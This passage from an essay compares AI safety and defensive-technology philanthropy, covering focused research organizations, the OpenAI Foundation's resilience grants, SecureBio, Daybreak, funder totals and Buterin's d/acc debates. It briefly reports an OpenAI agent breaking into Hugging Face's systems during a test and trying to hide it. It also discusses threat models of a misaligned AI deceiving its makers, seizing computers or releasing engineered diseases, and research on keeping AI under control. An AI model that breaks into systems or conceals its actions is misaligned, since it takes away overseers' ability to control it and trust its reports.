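Convergent asks each FRO to plan from the start for its work to continue through a permanent foundation, a public service or a business, which Convergent's founders call ".org", ".gov" and ".com". Each FRO also recruits a committee of experts to help it find users. Lean has chosen a foundation. Its five years end in mid-2028, when the FRO is due to disband and hand over to a nonprofit like those that support Rust and the Linux operating system.

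That foundation will need a steady income. An endowment that pays out 4% a year would have to hold $125 million to fund the present team, which costs $5 million a year. A smaller team of eight engineers would cost $2 million a year, which 20 companies could cover by giving $100,000 each. The foundation has a good chance of finding these sponsors, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all use Lean.

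Companies that donate can also influence what the engineers work on. Amazon employs de Moura and is the FRO's largest donor, and it may care more about cloud security than about tools for teaching mathematics. Cook says Lean is kept outside the company because customers and auditors trust a proof more easily if they can examine the tools behind it. Since the code is open, unhappy users could copy it and continue without Amazon, though they would have to pay their own engineers.

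Defensive products without rich users would be harder to sustain. A finished map of drug targets costs little to store, and a government archive could keep it, but a virus sensor needs factories, spare parts and updates for new viruses. A company that takes over the sensor may raise the price or make the design proprietary. A FRO could guard against this by publishing the design under a permanent free license before transferring anything, though the company would then pay less for the business.

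### Few finished cases

Marblestone told FAS in 2025 that a small number of FROs had become new nonprofits and that the first major commercial spinouts were still to come. E11 Bio, one of the earliest FROs, dates from 2022 according to its *Focused Research Organization*, so a full five-year term would not end until 2027. Rodriques calls the model "still an experiment".

The early technical results are promising. The Parallel Squared Technology Institute has improved the cost-performance of protein analysis 27-fold, and other FROs have released large datasets and tested brain devices in people. Lean is the most visible success, but it had ten years of development and a devoted community before Convergent became involved. A fair judgment has to cover the whole portfolio. Convergent Research reports almost $400 million in funding since 2021, an average of nearly $40 million for each of the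 ten FROs. Some of them will probably build things that few people use, but one very good result could still justify the total.

Changing milestones make failures harder to see. Convergent's founders began with fixed numerical targets but found that nobody could set the right ones years ahead. They now prefer a firm long-term aim, with nearer goals that a team revises several times a year. This is sensible for research, but a team that promised a hundredfold improvement and achieved tenfold could describe the difference as a change of plan. The founders therefore recommend set points at which a FRO must decide whether to continue or stop. These decisions would be more convincing if Convergent published them, because it raises money for the projects it oversees.

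Outside evaluation has barely begun. The University of Glasgow's *Focused Research Organisations* (2025) announced a study, led by Gemma Milne, of whether the model could help British research. Convergent's UK branch is a partner in the study and will be a useful source of data, but it has a stake in the findings.

### Finding the next $30 million

Convergent counts more than 30 funders across all its FROs, but each FRO depends on far fewer. Lean began with three. Rodriques describes the usual funding process as "somewhat ad hoc", with someone matching a project to a philanthropist who happens to like it. A FRO that runs short of money in its third year is in particular trouble because it has no product or shares to sell.

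Convergent's main remedy is to raise as much of the budget as possible at the start, preferably from several donors. It also wants to start some projects with just enough money to test the riskiest step. Rodriques says founders should keep talking to funders even when they don't need money, and strongly disagrees with those who think five years of funding means they can stop.

Governments could pay for many more focused research organizations (FROs). In 2025 the US National Science Foundation announced its Tech Labs program, worth up to $1 billion, for independent research organizations. If all of that money went to FROs, it would fund between 20 and 50. Open competitions would also give a chance to scientists who have no connections to billionaire donors. But if a FRO's only funder is an agency that cancels the program in year two, the FRO will have no finished work to give away.

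## OpenAI's money for resilience to AI

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has committed $25 billion to curing disease and to "AI resilience", its name for work that helps society withstand the risks of AI. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has separately promised $1 billion in help to people who protect water systems, power grids and other essential services. The Foundation, which controls the company, makes cash grants, while the company mostly offers cheap or free use of its own models. By November 2026 the Foundation had published very little about where its resilience money was going.

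### A nonprofit with $130 billion in shares

OpenAI started as a nonprofit and moved its main operations into a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. After that the nonprofit gave away little. It made $7.6 million in grants in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with shares worth roughly $130 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025).

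The $25 billion commitment dates from the same month. The Foundation doesn't seem to have said how it will divide the money between resilience and disease, or when it will finish spending it. In March 2026 Bret Taylor, who chairs the Foundation's board, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that he expected it to invest a total of at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs, resilience and community programs. Some of that falls outside the $25 billion commitment. Even if all of it counted, the Foundation would need 25 years to meet the commitment at $1 billion a year.

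Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) cites an Inside Philanthropy report that the Foundation had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programs by late September, and had approved grant agreements worth over $750 million. Approved agreements count toward the one-year goal, so the Foundation could meet it long before grantees receive the money.

### Zaremba's four areas

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to the Foundation to run the resilience program. He set out its plans in June 2026 in *Resilience in the age of AI*. OpenAI's early team believed that AI would benefit society mainly if researchers solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Zaremba still considers this critical, but now calls it "only one part of the puzzle". He compares AI to electricity, which became safe through insulated wires, circuit breakers, building codes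 and independent testing. The program starts with four areas:

- **Bio-resilience** covers preventing, detecting and responding to engineered pandemics, with protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical treatments among the tools.
- **Cyber-resilience** is for important organizations that can't afford to defend themselves against attackers who use AI.
- **AI model safety** includes alignment research, independent testing, and public infrastructure for checking that companies deploy models safely.
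- **AI's impact on young people** begins with independent research on how AI affects their learning, relationships and development.

Bio-resilience is close to what Balvi was already funding in 2022, and Buterin's essays cover much of cyber-resilience. The work on young people has little to do with d/acc. The comparison with electricity has a weakness, because hackers look for ways around each new defense, while faulty wiring doesn't adapt to a circuit breaker.

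In the same essay, Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants. That is less than CryptoRelief's $190 million for Buterin's research projects, so most of the Foundation's much larger funding is still to come. Manifund estimates that the Foundation will give $250 million for AI safety in 2026, which would make it the second-largest donor in the field.

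As of November 1, the Foundation had published neither a list of these grants nor a way to apply for one. By contrast, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million from the Foundation's disease program and named grantees such as OpenADMET, which will create open data on how the body absorbs drugs. The resilience team is small, with three publicly named members, and may be slower. Some biosecurity projects may also need discretion, but that would not explain why grants for research on young people are unlisted too.

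### $17.2 million for a faster warning

SecureBio, an American nonprofit, reports receiving $17.2 million from the Foundation to detect new outbreaks faster. Most tests look for a fixed list of germs, so they could miss an engineered virus. SecureBio instead reads the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs without choosing in advance what to look for, a method called metagenomic sequencing.

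SecureBio currently needs 14 days to get from a sample to a result that officials can act on. It wants to cut this to three days within a year. If infections double every three days, a warning 11 days earlier would come when there are about one-thirteenth as many infections (2 to the power of 11/3 is about 13).

The grant also pays for more sequencing, up to an average of 80 billion read pairs a week. Each pair comes from the two ends of one fragment of genetic material. If one fragment in ten billion belongs to a new virus, SecureBio would see about eight such fragments a week. With a tenth as much sequencing, it would see one or none, and could easily dismiss a single fragment as an error. SecureBio will also add nasal swabs in three more cities and hire consultants to look for ways an attacker could evade the system.

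SecureBio has a clear use for the extra money. Its laboratory can process more than 80 samples a week but has been running well below that because supplies are so expensive. Most of the gain in speed should come from better transport and automation, which are easier to plan than a scientific discovery. Coefficient Giving and others paid to develop the system, so the Foundation can claim credit only for making it faster. As with a focused research organization, anyone can check in a year whether the team has met its target.

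### Rosalind Biodefense

In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for research in biology and medicine. The next month it announced a program for people who want to use the model against pandemics. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI describes the program as support for "defensive acceleration", which it defines as making sure advanced AI favors the people building society's defenses. It uses the phrase without mentioning Buterin or Clifford.

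OpenAI lets developers it has vetted use GPT-Rosalind for free. For example, a developer building software to predict how a virus will spread through a city's hospitals could use the model to summarize hundreds of studies, combine data that hospitals record in different formats, and help write the simulation. OpenAI also welcomes projects on early detection, vaccines, treatments, and measures such as masks and clean air.

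The first partners include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs and tests possible treatments for new biological threats, and CEPI, which wants to be able to develop a vaccine within 100 days of an outbreak. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to use GPT-Rosalind to screen altered enzymes. These organizations were doing this work before they had the model, and OpenAI attached no dollar value to the program. A fair test of how much the model helps would compare how long the same task takes them with and without it.

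### What Daybreak's $1 billion buys

Daybreak, the company's equivalent for computer security, also began in May 2026. It has two tiers. Daybreak Blue uses OpenAI's mainstream models for ordinary defensive work. Daybreak Red gives organizations with separate approval access to a specialized model, which TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* describes as having "almost no safeguards".

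On September 3, OpenAI committed $1 billion to a new program, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). OpenAI is giving priority to water utilities, electric grid operators, local governments, small banks, nonprofits and volunteers who maintain open-source software, starting in the United States. It wants them to use the whole sum within six months, by about March 2027.

The $1 billion is "credit against OpenAI's own products", in the words of Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*, along with training and technical support. None of this is a cash grant, so a water utility can use it to search old code for flaws, but not to hire a security engineer or replace a 20-year-old pump controller.

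The value of such a gift is also hard to determine. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If they split the whole $1 billion equally, each would receive $20,000 in credit. Suppose the computing behind that credit costs OpenAI $8,000, and a small utility would have paid at most $5,000 for it. OpenAI could truthfully call this a $20,000 gift, although it gave up $8,000 and saved the utility no more than $5,000. The benefit to the town could still be worth far more than $20,000 if the utility uses the credit to fix a flaw that would have let someone shut off the water.

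Fixing flaws takes people as well as software. If the model finds 200 flaws and the utility's only technician can repair five a week, repairing them all will take 40 weeks. OpenAI seems aware of this. It is running a pilot with MS-ISAC, an organization that helps American state and local governments share information about cyberattacks. The pilot provides access to the models, guided training and help deciding which flaws to fix first.

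In one encouraging case, OpenAI reports that after attacks on American water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with technical help. Teams used the credits to write and test fixes while the water kept running. The account is OpenAI's own and doesn't give the number of utilities or fixes, but repairs are a much better measure of success than credits.

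The program also has a commercial side. A week later, OpenAI offered every verified government body Daybreak Blue at half the normal price, and let them request Red at full price. If some of the $1 billion is spent on half-price deals, OpenAI will receive a dollar of revenue for each dollar of that subsidy.

### What other AI companies give

Anthropic and Google have joined OpenAI in at least two defensive efforts. The larger is a British AI Biosecurity Lab, which the UK government announced in October 2026 and will fund with £100 million. The lab will be an independent nonprofit that tries to find new biological threats early and speed up vaccines and treatments. Stan (2026) reports in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies' share is also not in cash. The chipmaker Nvidia made a similar offer to British AI safety researchers that month.

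| Donor | For | Amount | Form | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion | Subsidized model access, training, support | Six months (target) |
| OpenAI | UK AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Computing and model credits, access to models | Not stated |
| Anthropic | UK AI Biosecurity Lab | Up to £100 million | Model credits, access to models, technical support | Not stated |
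| Google DeepMind | UK AI Biosecurity Lab | No sum stated | Joint research, possible access to models | Not stated |
| Nvidia | UK AI safety and security research | $250 million | Computing | Five years |
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others | AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Cash grants | Since 2023 |

The AI Safety Fund is the only cash entry in the table and by far the smallest sum. It has paid for some defensive work. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, lists a project at the California Institute of Technology to detect proteins that imitate dangerous ones. But by November 2026 the fund had announced no new grantees that year, and it appears to be winding down. OpenAI also makes small cash grants of its own. According to Scientific American, the recipients of one $1 million pool included the Nuclear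 Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on biological as well as nuclear dangers.

AI companies have reason to prefer credits, because they can supply computing at cost and gain users. Credits suit a laboratory that already has staff and needs more computing, but they are much less useful to a school that needs air filters.

### The case for vetting users

OpenAI restricts access to GPT-Rosalind and Daybreak Red because their capabilities could also help attackers. A model that finds flaws for a utility to fix could also find them for a criminal, and one that helps design a vaccine might help someone alter a virus. OpenAI has applied extra safeguards against biological misuse since July 2025, when it first treated one of its models as highly capable in biology. The Miami Herald describes Rosalind Biodefense as the company's response to its own warning.

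The main argument for vetting is that it gives defenders time to fix flaws before criminals can exploit them. Suppose a new model can find a serious flaw in a pump controller that 1,000 utilities use. The manufacturer needs 30 days to write a fix and get it installed, and criminals need five days to turn the flaw into an attack. If everyone gets the model on the same day, the criminals have 25 days in which to attack. If the manufacturer gets the model 60 days early, the fix can be in place 30 days before the criminals get access.

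OpenAI calls this head start the "defender's window" and expects it to close as models around the world improve. The plan also fails if an approved user leaks access, or if the utilities don't install the fix. In biology a 60-day head start would achieve much less, because people have to test and manufacture a vaccine and can't distribute it like a software update. OpenAI therefore has a stronger reason to restrict a biology model, but it would have to keep the model restricted for years, and other developers may not do the same.

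### How well it fits d/acc

OpenAI's programs share d/acc's defensive aim but conflict with its support for decentralization. Users can't inspect the models or run them on their own computers, and they need OpenAI's permission to use them. OpenAI warns on its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* form that applying guarantees neither funding nor access. Rosalind Biodefense is open to qualified applicants worldwide, but OpenAI decides who is qualified. It would probably approve a national laboratory more readily than a group like RaDVaC, whose members gave themselves homemade nasal vaccines.

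Daybreak's existing users also include defense organizations and police, so some of the security agencies that Buterin distrusts may get powerful tools before the public does. An army could use Daybreak Red to protect its own networks, but learning about flaws might also help it attack other networks.

OpenAI's approach is therefore closer to Clifford's def/acc, which allows closed products. But people can use a closed model to make things that are open. If a volunteer uses Daybreak to repair a free software library, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people OpenAI would never approve. OpenAI could require such sharing where it is safe, as Balvi does with its grants, but its announcements of the two programs include no such condition.

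The Foundation's cash is easier to reconcile with d/acc. SecureBio wants defenses that "don't depend on any single company's safeguards", and its grant lets it publish what it likes. Air filters and protective equipment, which Zaremba also wants to support, fit d/acc even better because they are of so little use to an attacker that nobody needs to vet the people who get them.

### Who benefits from the warning

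An obvious objection is that OpenAI helps create the danger it offers to defend against. Two months before the company announced the $1 billion, one of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test and tried to hide what it had done. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) mentions the breach and OpenAI's preparations to sell shares to the public. A large gift to water utilities is good publicity at such a time. It may also create paying customers, since a utility that has organized its security around Daybreak will still need it when the credits run out.

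The help still has value. Other companies' models would threaten water systems even if OpenAI stopped building its own, and a company that profits from a risky technology should arguably pay for some of the protection. A utility can limit its dependence on OpenAI by keeping its tests and fixes in a form that works with any model.

The Foundation has a different conflict of interest, because its wealth is largely OpenAI shares. For example, its grantee SecureBio also tests AI models for biological risks, including before their release. If SecureBio published a finding that cut OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation's $130 billion stake would lose $1.3 billion, about 75 times SecureBio's grant.

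SecureBio's detection and AI teams have separate leaders and budgets, only the detection team can spend the grant, and the Foundation accepted that the money would not influence what SecureBio says about any company's models. These are good safeguards against direct pressure, but they do less to address SecureBio's need for future funding. The grant covers a year of work, and building a system for a whole country will take much more money. A grant lasting several years would give SecureBio more freedom to publish bad news.

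The Foundation and the company are also less separate than their budgets. Taylor chairs both boards, and SecureBio's conversations with Zaremba began while Zaremba still worked for the company. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, which adds expertise but doesn't change where the Foundation's money comes from. The Foundation could reassure outsiders by letting an independent panel choose the grants for testing AI models, and by publishing the panel's decisions. Until the Foundation publishes its resilience grants, outsiders can't tell how many go to organizations that also evaluate OpenAI's models.

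## How these priorities compare with AI safety philanthropy

Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to AI safety, expects to commit over $1 billion to the field in 2026. That is more than five times what CryptoRelief has sent or promised to Vitalik Buterin's research projects since 2022. Mainstream AI safety donors mostly pay people to study AI models, shape policy and build up the field, while d/acc funders mostly pay for ways to protect society if something goes wrong. The two groups overlap most in biosecurity, where Coefficient Giving now gives about four times Balvi's average per year.

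### From $168 million to over $1 billion

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical research on AI safety, security, and "field-building", which includes training people to work on these problems. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed another $352 million. Its biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million for 2026 by September.

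Coefficient Giving didn't count on this growth. In March, its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time creating organizations that could use more money later. By September, its staff thought powerful AI might arrive within a few years and expected a wave of new donations. They wanted grantees to be ready for the money, since hiring good researchers takes time. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimates that the new money could total $40 billion a year and links it to two AI companies' plans to go public.

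Other donors are growing too. Manifund estimates that Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, will direct about $200 million to AI safety in 2026. Macroscopic Ventures plans to give up to $100 million, some of it for other causes such as animal welfare. The Astralis Foundation, which takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, hopes to reach about $100 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, recommended $63.1 million in its main 2026 round. It had recommended $34.3 million in 2025, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

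Manifund's estimates for the funders in its table total about $1.85 billion for 2026, compared with roughly $570 million for 2025. The totals count some money twice because some of these funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. In July, Manifund observed that the big donors, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had all been in the field for a long time, and that public interest in AI had not yet produced many new ones.

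### Why the totals disagree

Manifund puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants for 2025 at $409 million, $58 million more than Coefficient Giving's own figure. Manifund added up two public lists of grants, one for AI ($324.3 million) and one for global catastrophic risks in general ($85.0 million). The second list probably includes some grants that have little to do with AI.

The lists are also incomplete. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving announced $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving, but the grant was still missing from the public database in November. Old entries also change. The 2025 total on the second list was $97.0 million until Coefficient Giving apparently moved or reclassified some grants.

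The estimate for Longview is less reliable because it comes from a target in hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. Longview reports that it directed over $75 million to all causes in 2025, and one of its staff said that over $60 million of this was for AI.

These totals also mix targets, pledges, commitments and cash. A target is what a donor hopes to give, a pledge is a public promise, a commitment is a grant the donor has approved, and cash is what the grantee has received. For example, Coefficient Giving is renewing its support for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, with $68 million over three years. The whole sum can count toward one year's commitments, although the grant provides only about $23 million a year.

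### The funders side by side

Balvi publishes no yearly total, so the table spreads the $190 million for Buterin's research projects evenly over 2022 to 2026. Some of that money may have gone to projects outside Balvi.

| Funder | Yearly sum | Kind of figure | Pays for | Instrument | Openness required | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI | Over $1 billion (2026) | Expected commitments | Research, security, field-building | Grants, some shares | None stated | A grantmaker and usually one approver |
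| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | Over $150 million (2026, by September) | Grants, payment dates not stated | Protection from severe pandemics | Grants, some shares | None stated | A grantmaker and usually one approver |
| Longview | $200 million (2026) | Target | AI safety | Advice to donors, private funds | None stated | Donors and Longview's staff |
| Macroscopic | Up to $100 million (2026) | Plan | AI misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems | Grants, investments | None stated | Staff |
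| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $63.1 million (2026) | Recommended grants | Mostly reducing existential risk from AI | Grants, matching pledges | None stated | Twelve recommenders, two donors |
| Balvi | About $38 million (average) | Cash received plus promises | Clean air, vaccines, detection, Long Covid | Grants | Yes, where viable | Buterin, with scientific advisers |
| Buterin's 16,384 ether | $45 million over several years | Pledge, at January 2026 prices | Open hardware, privacy software, biotechnology | Not stated | Open and verifiable designs | Buterin |
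| Foresight Institute | About $3 million (2026) | Announced budget | Security, neurotechnology, longevity and other fields | Grants, desks, computing | Yes | Staff and technical advisers |
| Entrepreneurs First, def/acc | $250,000 per company (2024) | Investment offer, total not published | Defensive startups | Shares and a SAFE | No | Investment committee |

The d/acc funders ask for more openness than the mainstream donors do. At the other extreme, Longview's private funds report to their donors instead of the public, which lets them support confidential projects, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, a fundraising post for another Longview fund. Some security work, such as searching for ways to evade an outbreak detector, needs secrecy. But if the funder also keeps its reports private, outsiders can't tell whether the secrecy protects the public or hides a bad grant.

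D/acc funders don't always make grant decisions in a more decentralized way than AI safety funders. Buterin directs Balvi himself, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund has twelve part-time recommenders. About 40 other people can each approve quick grants from a budget of $400,000 to $500,000. The fund also offers matching pledges, which pay out only if a charity raises money elsewhere, so that charities depend less on one source. But Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz supply all the money for the main 2026 round, and in October they refused to pay the rest of one recommended grant because of the recipient's public statements.

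The 2026 round had separate tracks named Freedom and Fairness. The fund expected to recommend $2 million to $4 million through the Freedom track but recommended $31.2 million, almost half the round. If the track's name reflects what it funds, some mainstream donors and their advisers care a good deal about freedom, one of d/acc's main concerns.

### Two ideas of where the danger lies

Most mainstream donors worry that AI itself could be the attacker. Suppose a company builds a system that can do all of its researchers' work but has learned to pursue goals its makers didn't intend. Clean air would not stop the system from misleading its makers or taking over their computers. A donor with this worry has good reason to fund Redwood Research, which looks for ways to keep an AI system under control even if it is trying to misbehave. Coefficient Giving recently approved more than $70 million for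 Redwood over two years. Coefficient describes its overall approach to AI as diversified, without a single theory of what will make things go well.

Buterin, who distrusts central control, worries at least as much about whoever ends up in charge. He would rather make the world harder to attack than hope that the leading company or government has safe AI and good leaders. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) calls this approach "armor the sheep", as opposed to hunting down all the wolves.

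In the same essay, he supports mainstream work, including alignment research, rules that make AI companies more transparent, and slowing down the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). But he objects to the assumption that the only safe path is for one well-meaning group to win the race.

In November 2026 this disagreement resurfaced in a debate over what worried employees of AI companies should do. Some people want them to quit and warn the public, a strategy known as SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). The blogger Scott Alexander would rather keep open a "plan C", in which the more careful companies build powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safer. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) argues that this is in practice the same as a more openly domineering plan, because in both cases a few people decide they are the good guys and race ahead.

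Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, also disagrees with Alexander but points out that Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause. Plan C therefore seems to be a fallback. Buterin's strongest point may be that if several companies adopted it, each would see the others' lead as a danger and speed up, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). He would instead combine public access to models with distributed defenses, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) adds that he favors splitting model weights, presumably so that nobody could run a powerful model alone.

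Calling mainstream donors supporters of plan C would be unfair. Coefficient Giving thinks many employees of leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects, and Project Tailwind is meant to help such founders. Tallinn wants speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI.

### If powerful AI is only a few years away

In *d/acc*, Buterin sets out the criticism he found most compelling, which came from the AI safety community. The critics argue that if strong AI were 50 years away, people could concentrate on building good defenses, but human-level AI may be three years away, with superintelligence three years after that. In that case, they say, accelerating good technology isn't enough, and governments also have to slow down the dangerous kind, even if this upsets powerful people.

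For example, suppose a country has 100,000 schools, and its installers can fit air filters and far-UVC lamps in 10,000 of them a year. If superintelligence arrives after six years, 40,000 schools will still be unprotected.

Buterin admits that his first essay offered little here beyond vague appeals not to build risky AI. His 2025 answer begins with legal liability, first for users, because they decide what the AI does. The threat of lawsuits should push them toward AI tools that people direct closely and away from systems that act on their own.

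The usual objection to holding users liable is that many couldn't pay for a large disaster. Buterin thinks this matters less than it seems, because an AI company's average customer has enough to lose that they would demand a safer product. He would still extend liability to companies that develop the AI or offer it as a service, and to owners of poorly secured equipment that an AI takes over.

An advantage of liability is that legislators don't need to predict how the technology will develop. In 2024 a Californian bill, SB-1047, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterward, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million, far below that threshold. But a court might take four years to decide a case about an accident. Buterin also concedes that liability would not restrain militaries, which he considers the most likely source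 of a catastrophe.

If liability were too weak, Buterin would turn to his proposal for chips that need weekly approval to keep running. Withholding approval could cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99%. Three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, would have to sign each approval. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the signers couldn't keep one army's data center running while shutting down the rest. Laptops would be exempt, and the system would inconvenience developers little until an emergency. Buterin thinks one year of "wartime mode" could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency.

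This plan has a timing problem of its own. Chips sold before the rule would have no switch. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year and nobody retires an old chip. After *t* years, the old chips' share of the total is

1 / 2ᵗ.

That share is still 25% after two years and falls below 10% only after about 3.3 years. If human-level AI is three years away, governments would have to require the switches almost immediately for a 90% cut to be possible in time. They could achieve that cut sooner by forcing data centers to replace or modify old chips, but that would cost much more.

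Buterin calls both measures stopgaps because he expects a laptop to do within five years what takes a supercomputer today. The extra time would be used to build better defenses. His reply therefore accepts most of the objection that defenses alone are too slow if AI is coming soon. He may also have become less hopeful about slowing AI down. Dobler (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin warnt*, reported in November that Buterin saw no prospect of doing so. If so, his approach has to rely more on liability and faster defenses.

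Mainstream AI safety funders have already supported research on similar controls. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* mention a 2024 grant round for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", meaning chips that can enforce rules about their own use.

### Would the defenses hold?

Buterin thinks people underrate defense even on short AI timelines. His main example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI system kills almost everyone in 2030 with engineered diseases. Buterin objects that the AI's powers grow enormously in the scenario while everyone else's defenses stay about the same. He argues that if one AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second-best AI can install air filters.

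He offers rough numbers for how well such defenses might work. Better air might cut the spread of a disease by a factor of 4, fast testing by 3, and stronger immune defenses in the airways by 1.5. If the effects multiply, they cut it by

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. Dividing that number by 18 leaves at most one, so an outbreak would stop growing. If the three factors were only 2, 1.5 and 1.2, their product would be 3.6. Measles would still spread quickly, but the original Covid virus, which caused about three new infections per case, would die out.

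Buterin thinks this might deter a hostile superintelligence that already has a lot to lose, by creating a good chance that its attack would partly fail, but he doesn't claim it would make people safe. Deterrence also requires that the AI can't hack every country's defenses at once, control local security forces everywhere, or persuade people that they don't need protection.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that longer timelines leave more room for defense and that hostility to open-source AI is becoming riskier. But he expects a safe AI six months behind a hostile one to lose. He also compares superintelligence to murder. Police look for murderers because nobody can give everyone body armor, and he thinks the most powerful AI similarly has to be trustworthy.

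Other researchers replied to his post. Abram Demski pointed out that if all the best AI systems are part of the plot, they can withhold good defenses or produce poor ones. Tom Davidson was more hopeful, because rolling out physical equipment takes years and six months might not matter much. He suggested that human experts could list the 50 best defensive projects themselves and become suspicious if the AI left out a good one.

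Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions encouraged by chatbots when the problem appeared. He added that even Covid had not led to massive investment in defenses ahead of the next disaster. This is a good argument against expecting defenses to appear by themselves, and a reason to donate to efforts to build them.

The most useful lesson for donors is that a simple defense installed in 2027 is much more dependable than one that only an advanced AI could design in 2029. A school's air filter, for example, will still clean the air in 2030, whichever AI is the most powerful by then. A donor who takes Kokotajlo's worry seriously could still fund filters, masks and secure software now, and should prefer equipment that works without an internet connection.

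### Shared work in biosecurity and security

Three of the four parts of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity plan resemble Balvi's priorities: making buildings safer from germs, detecting pathogens without knowing in advance what they are, and developing medical treatments and vaccines quickly. The fourth is protective equipment such as elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber masks with replaceable filters. PopVax already has support from both funders.

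Coefficient Giving and Balvi differ in the disasters they focus on. Coefficient Giving plans for engineered catastrophes, so stockpiling respirators may be worthwhile even if nobody uses them for 20 years. Balvi also cares about ordinary Covid infections and their lasting effects. School ventilation helps with both, but research on Long Covid would do little in the first month of an engineered pandemic.

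These funders' relative size has changed quickly. Balvi's average of $38 million a year is more than the $30 million Coefficient Giving gave for biosecurity in 2024. At that time, someone with a good idea for cleaner air could reasonably have seen Balvi as one of the main funders to approach.

Funders of defensive technology and AI safety philanthropies also both support security work. The AI Safety Fund gave more than $5 million to 11 projects in a round announced by the Frontier Model Forum. One recipient was the Institute for Decentralized AI, which is working on ways to oversee networks of AI agents without a single overseer. Another was FAR AI, which has also received a grant from Foresight.

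In October 2026 BlueDot Impact and Entrepreneurs First announced Fulcrum, a joint program for founders that starts with a seven-day remote challenge. BlueDot will consider those who finish for grants, and Entrepreneurs First may offer them fellowships or investments. Entrepreneurs First is Clifford's old firm, and BlueDot is a training organization that received $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. Fulcrum is the closest thing to a successor to the def/acc program, although it covers AI safety in general.

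In October, Coefficient Giving announced that it and its main funder, Good Ventures, would by default donate their stakes in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. If a safety startup becomes very valuable, the gains will pay for mosquito nets. This lets Coefficient Giving avoid profiting from the technology it wants to make safer and support strict AI laws without worrying about its own investments.

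### What another $10 million would buy

At recent prices, $10 million goes much further in some places than in others:

| Where the money goes | Recent price | What $10 million would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's AI work | $352 million committed in August 2026 | Less than one day at that pace |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million for two years | Less than three and a half months of support |
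| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $63.1 million for 115 grants | About 18 average grants |
| BlueDot's career grants | $5.65 million for 95 grants | About 168 grants for people moving into AI safety or biosecurity |
| Open-source Covid vaccine | $20 million for PopVax's vaccine | Half of a similar project |
| Corsi-Rosenthal boxes | $60 in materials each | Materials for about 166,000 boxes |
| Foresight's grants | About $3 million a year | More than three years of grants |
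| Defensive startups | $250,000 each from Entrepreneurs First | First investments in 40 companies |

Coefficient Giving recently approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. If ten of them make real progress on alignment, the grant will probably be a bargain. The filters would have a more certain but smaller effect.

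Averages can also mislead because donors usually fund the best projects first. Coefficient Giving has traditionally tried to make an extra dollar equally useful in each of its fields. Suppose the benefit of spending *x* on AI safety and *y* on biosecurity is

a ln x + b ln y,

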